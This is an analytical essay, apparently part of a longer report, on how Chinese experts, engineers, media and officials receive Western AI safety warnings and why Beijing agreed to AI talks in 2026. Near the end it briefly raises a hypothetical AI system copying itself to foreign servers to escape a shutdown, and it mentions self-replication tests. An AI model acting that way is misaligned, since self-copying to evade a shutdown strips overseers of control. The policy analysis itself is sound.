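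Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely but seem to have limited influence on policy. Paul Triolo, a consultant who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory could legally demand access to other companies' models before release (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). CnAISDA was designed as a coalition, which leaves nobody in charge. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains this design as a way for the government to promote several institutions without choosing a winner.

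Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the US and Chinese governments both have the "expertise-authority gap" that Xiao describes. If weak institutions proved that a country wasn't having a serious debate, the United States wouldn't be having one either.

Experts without formal power can supply the words and categories that officials use. Chinese specialists got government support for CnAISDA, and loss of control has entered the official safety framework and Xi's speeches. Triolo called Xi's Shanghai remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and reported that a leading safety researcher joked that he could have written them. But it is hard to trace any of this to the proponents of talks. The accidents and new models of 2026 gave officials their own reasons to worry, and any influence the experts had on safety rules at home doesn't show that they changed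 anyone's opinion of American motives.

Alvin Wang Graylin, an honorary fellow at the Asia Society who contributed to the same publication, came back from Shanghai with a different impression. He reported that contacts close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as information control. He expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and proposals to guard against cyber, biological and chemical attackers to do better. He and Triolo may have heard from different people, since Triolo writes mainly about the safety institutes and Graylin about regulators and companies. The regulator's September reports also came out after both men had left. Their accounts agree with SCSP's on one point, that the institutes most worried about frontier risk do not make the rules.

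### Engineers and researchers

Several people at Chinese AI companies told Graylin that if Washington cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories short of chips are more likely to cut corners on testing. The companies have an interest in making this argument, and they might well use extra chips to train bigger models, but it is plausible that laboratories short of chips would cut testing first. The argument also treats the chip controls as evidence that Washington's concern about safety is insincere, which is the inference that advocates of talks need to weaken.

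Other engineers doubt that the worst dangers are near. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that to some people at top Chinese laboratories, the apocalypse feels like a first-world problem. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the newspaper that American laboratories are closer to the frontier and so "may see more dangerous things". That would explain the engineers' doubts without any suspicion of Americans. If she is right, Chinese engineers may become more worried as their own models improve, whatever advocates of talks write.

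Suspicion grew among engineers in September. ChinaTalk found that the technology sites Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai had sympathetically covered Liu Shengyu's attack on Anthropic. It concluded that the Chinese people who know American AI researchers best were starting to see anti-Chinese ideology as the researchers' only motive. A month later, ChinaTalk's *10 Takeaways from Q3* said that American safety rhetoric was "backfiring in China". These judgements are based on one popular essay, the comments beneath it and personal conversations, so they can't show what most engineers think. But they suggest that Amodei's demand for chip controls influenced engineers' opinion more that month than anything the proponents published.

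The experts most convinced of the danger were convinced before the present dispute. Zeng Yi wrote in a paper he shared with CBS News for its article *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the hidden danger of human extinction was "growing by the day". He had told the UN Security Council much the same in 2023, so his view doesn't show that he was persuaded recently.

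### The technology press and its readers

Calvin Duff carried out the most systematic study of how Western warnings reach Chinese readers, during a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. As AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) explains, Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays:

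- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which imagines a race between the United States and China
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, which describes the risks of powerful AI and treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat

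Duff estimates that Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* was probably read over a million times, as was coverage of Amodei's essay, and that coverage of the other two essays was probably read hundreds of thousands of times. Most of the coverage came from technology and financial outlets, including the WeChat accounts AI Era and Synced. State-affiliated organizations showed little interest beyond The Paper, a state media outlet that covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank that discussed a third.

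Duff found that 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essay's content. AI Era even called Amodei "gentle and elegant". Chinese readers were evidently willing to hear a warning from him even though he wants chip controls against their country.

But many of them may not have known that he wanted such controls. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, and for Amodei's essay the figure was 18 per cent. The financial news site Wallstreetcn published a nearly complete translation but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation referred to "large state entities" instead of the party. Duff thinks this was mostly because editors censored themselves, and partly because readers were more interested in technology.

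Readers who never see the hostile passages have little reason to suspect containment, so the calm reception may reflect the editing more than Chinese opinion of American motives. Nor does neutral coverage mean agreement. Duff's study is strong evidence that Chinese outlets pass on Western descriptions of the risk without ridicule, at least when they leave out the politics. The study covers Western essays, not the proponents' replies, though in April a widely syndicated Chinese commentary also picked up Bernie Sanders's panel with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. AI Frontiers published the findings in May 2026, four months before Amodei's slowdown essay made the hostile passages hard to miss.

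State media behaved in a similar way that September. On 10 September, Global Times ran a straightforward account of three Anthropic researchers' warning that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation. Three days later, the newspaper attacked Amodei's plan as a Cold War scheme. Unlike the researchers, who had described a danger, Amodei had also proposed measures against China.

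Apart from any suspicion of containment, many Chinese people doubt the warnings because they expect the state to be able to stop a dangerous machine. Kuo, in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, describes the imagined response in Beijing as pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, a Turkish retelling of the same New York Times report, quotes the writer Afra Wang as saying that officials able to cut off a whole city's electricity are unlikely to fear something that lives in a computer. Jie Cai, until recently an AI safety researcher at Tsinghua, says that most people around him in the industry dismiss the possibility of losing control of AI.

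Replies about American motives don't address the belief that China could stop a dangerous AI system by cutting its power. To answer that, advocates of talks would have to argue that a system could copy itself to servers abroad, where China couldn't cut the power. The Shanghai tests of self-replication did not show this.

Comments on Zhihu and interviews with technologists can't replace a representative survey. A useful one would separately measure whether respondents think the danger is real, whether they think Americans exaggerate it, and whether they would support talks anyway. It would also need to protect respondents, because people who fear the consequences of their answers may repeat the official position.

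### Why Beijing agreed to talks in 2026

Xi agreed in May 2026 to open an official dialogue, though not necessarily because the proponents had persuaded him. Zhao Hai had asked for official talks in January and Fu Ying for cooperation in February, but proponents had been making such requests for years. Alarm at Mythos or a wish to bargain over trade would explain the timing at least as well.

The American side changed its mind more clearly than the Chinese side did. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, says that Beijing at first gave American requests for AI talks a "cold shoulder", partly because it resented export controls. In his account, it changed its mind once it saw that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. The Trump administration then lost interest, and Vice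 President JD Vance openly mocked AI safety. Its interest returned only when Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos in the spring of 2026. If Gewirtz is right, Beijing had accepted the idea of talks by 2024 and had been waiting for a willing partner. He does not mention Chinese scholars, but an American official would not have seen their private advice.

Mythos also worried Beijing. Chan writes that the Chinese soon understood what its hacking ability meant for national security. According to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, officials have issued warnings about rogue agents and drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to stop people from using their models to write malicious code. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan says that China's system for reviewing models, which now focuses mostly on political content, could expand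 to cover cyberattacks fairly smoothly. Alarm therefore explains new rules at home better than talks with Washington, though it probably made Chinese security officials less inclined to object to the talks.

The case for bargaining rests partly on what Graylin's Chinese contacts asked for. In July, their most common request was that Washington take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, which they described as a way to show good faith without giving up much. The two governments also held the first session of their renewed AI dialogue during trade consultations in September. But they reportedly left chip controls out of the dialogue, and Graylin's contacts were not negotiating for the government. Bargaining seems to have influenced where the two sides met and who led the delegations more than whether Beijing agreed.

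The simplest explanation is that Beijing had almost nothing to lose by agreeing to talk. In the earlier example, the less China could lose by accepting a proposal, the less it needed to trust American good faith. If it could lose almost nothing, it should join the talks even if it thinks the Americans are almost certainly insincere. Its agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the proponents have changed its view of American motives.

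A decision that required Beijing to give something up would be stronger evidence of persuasion. Beijing faced such a decision in November, when a session of the dialogue was due and Washington tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen summit. If Beijing went ahead with the session, it probably values the talks for more than their use in the chip dispute. Neither government is known to have said whether the session took place.
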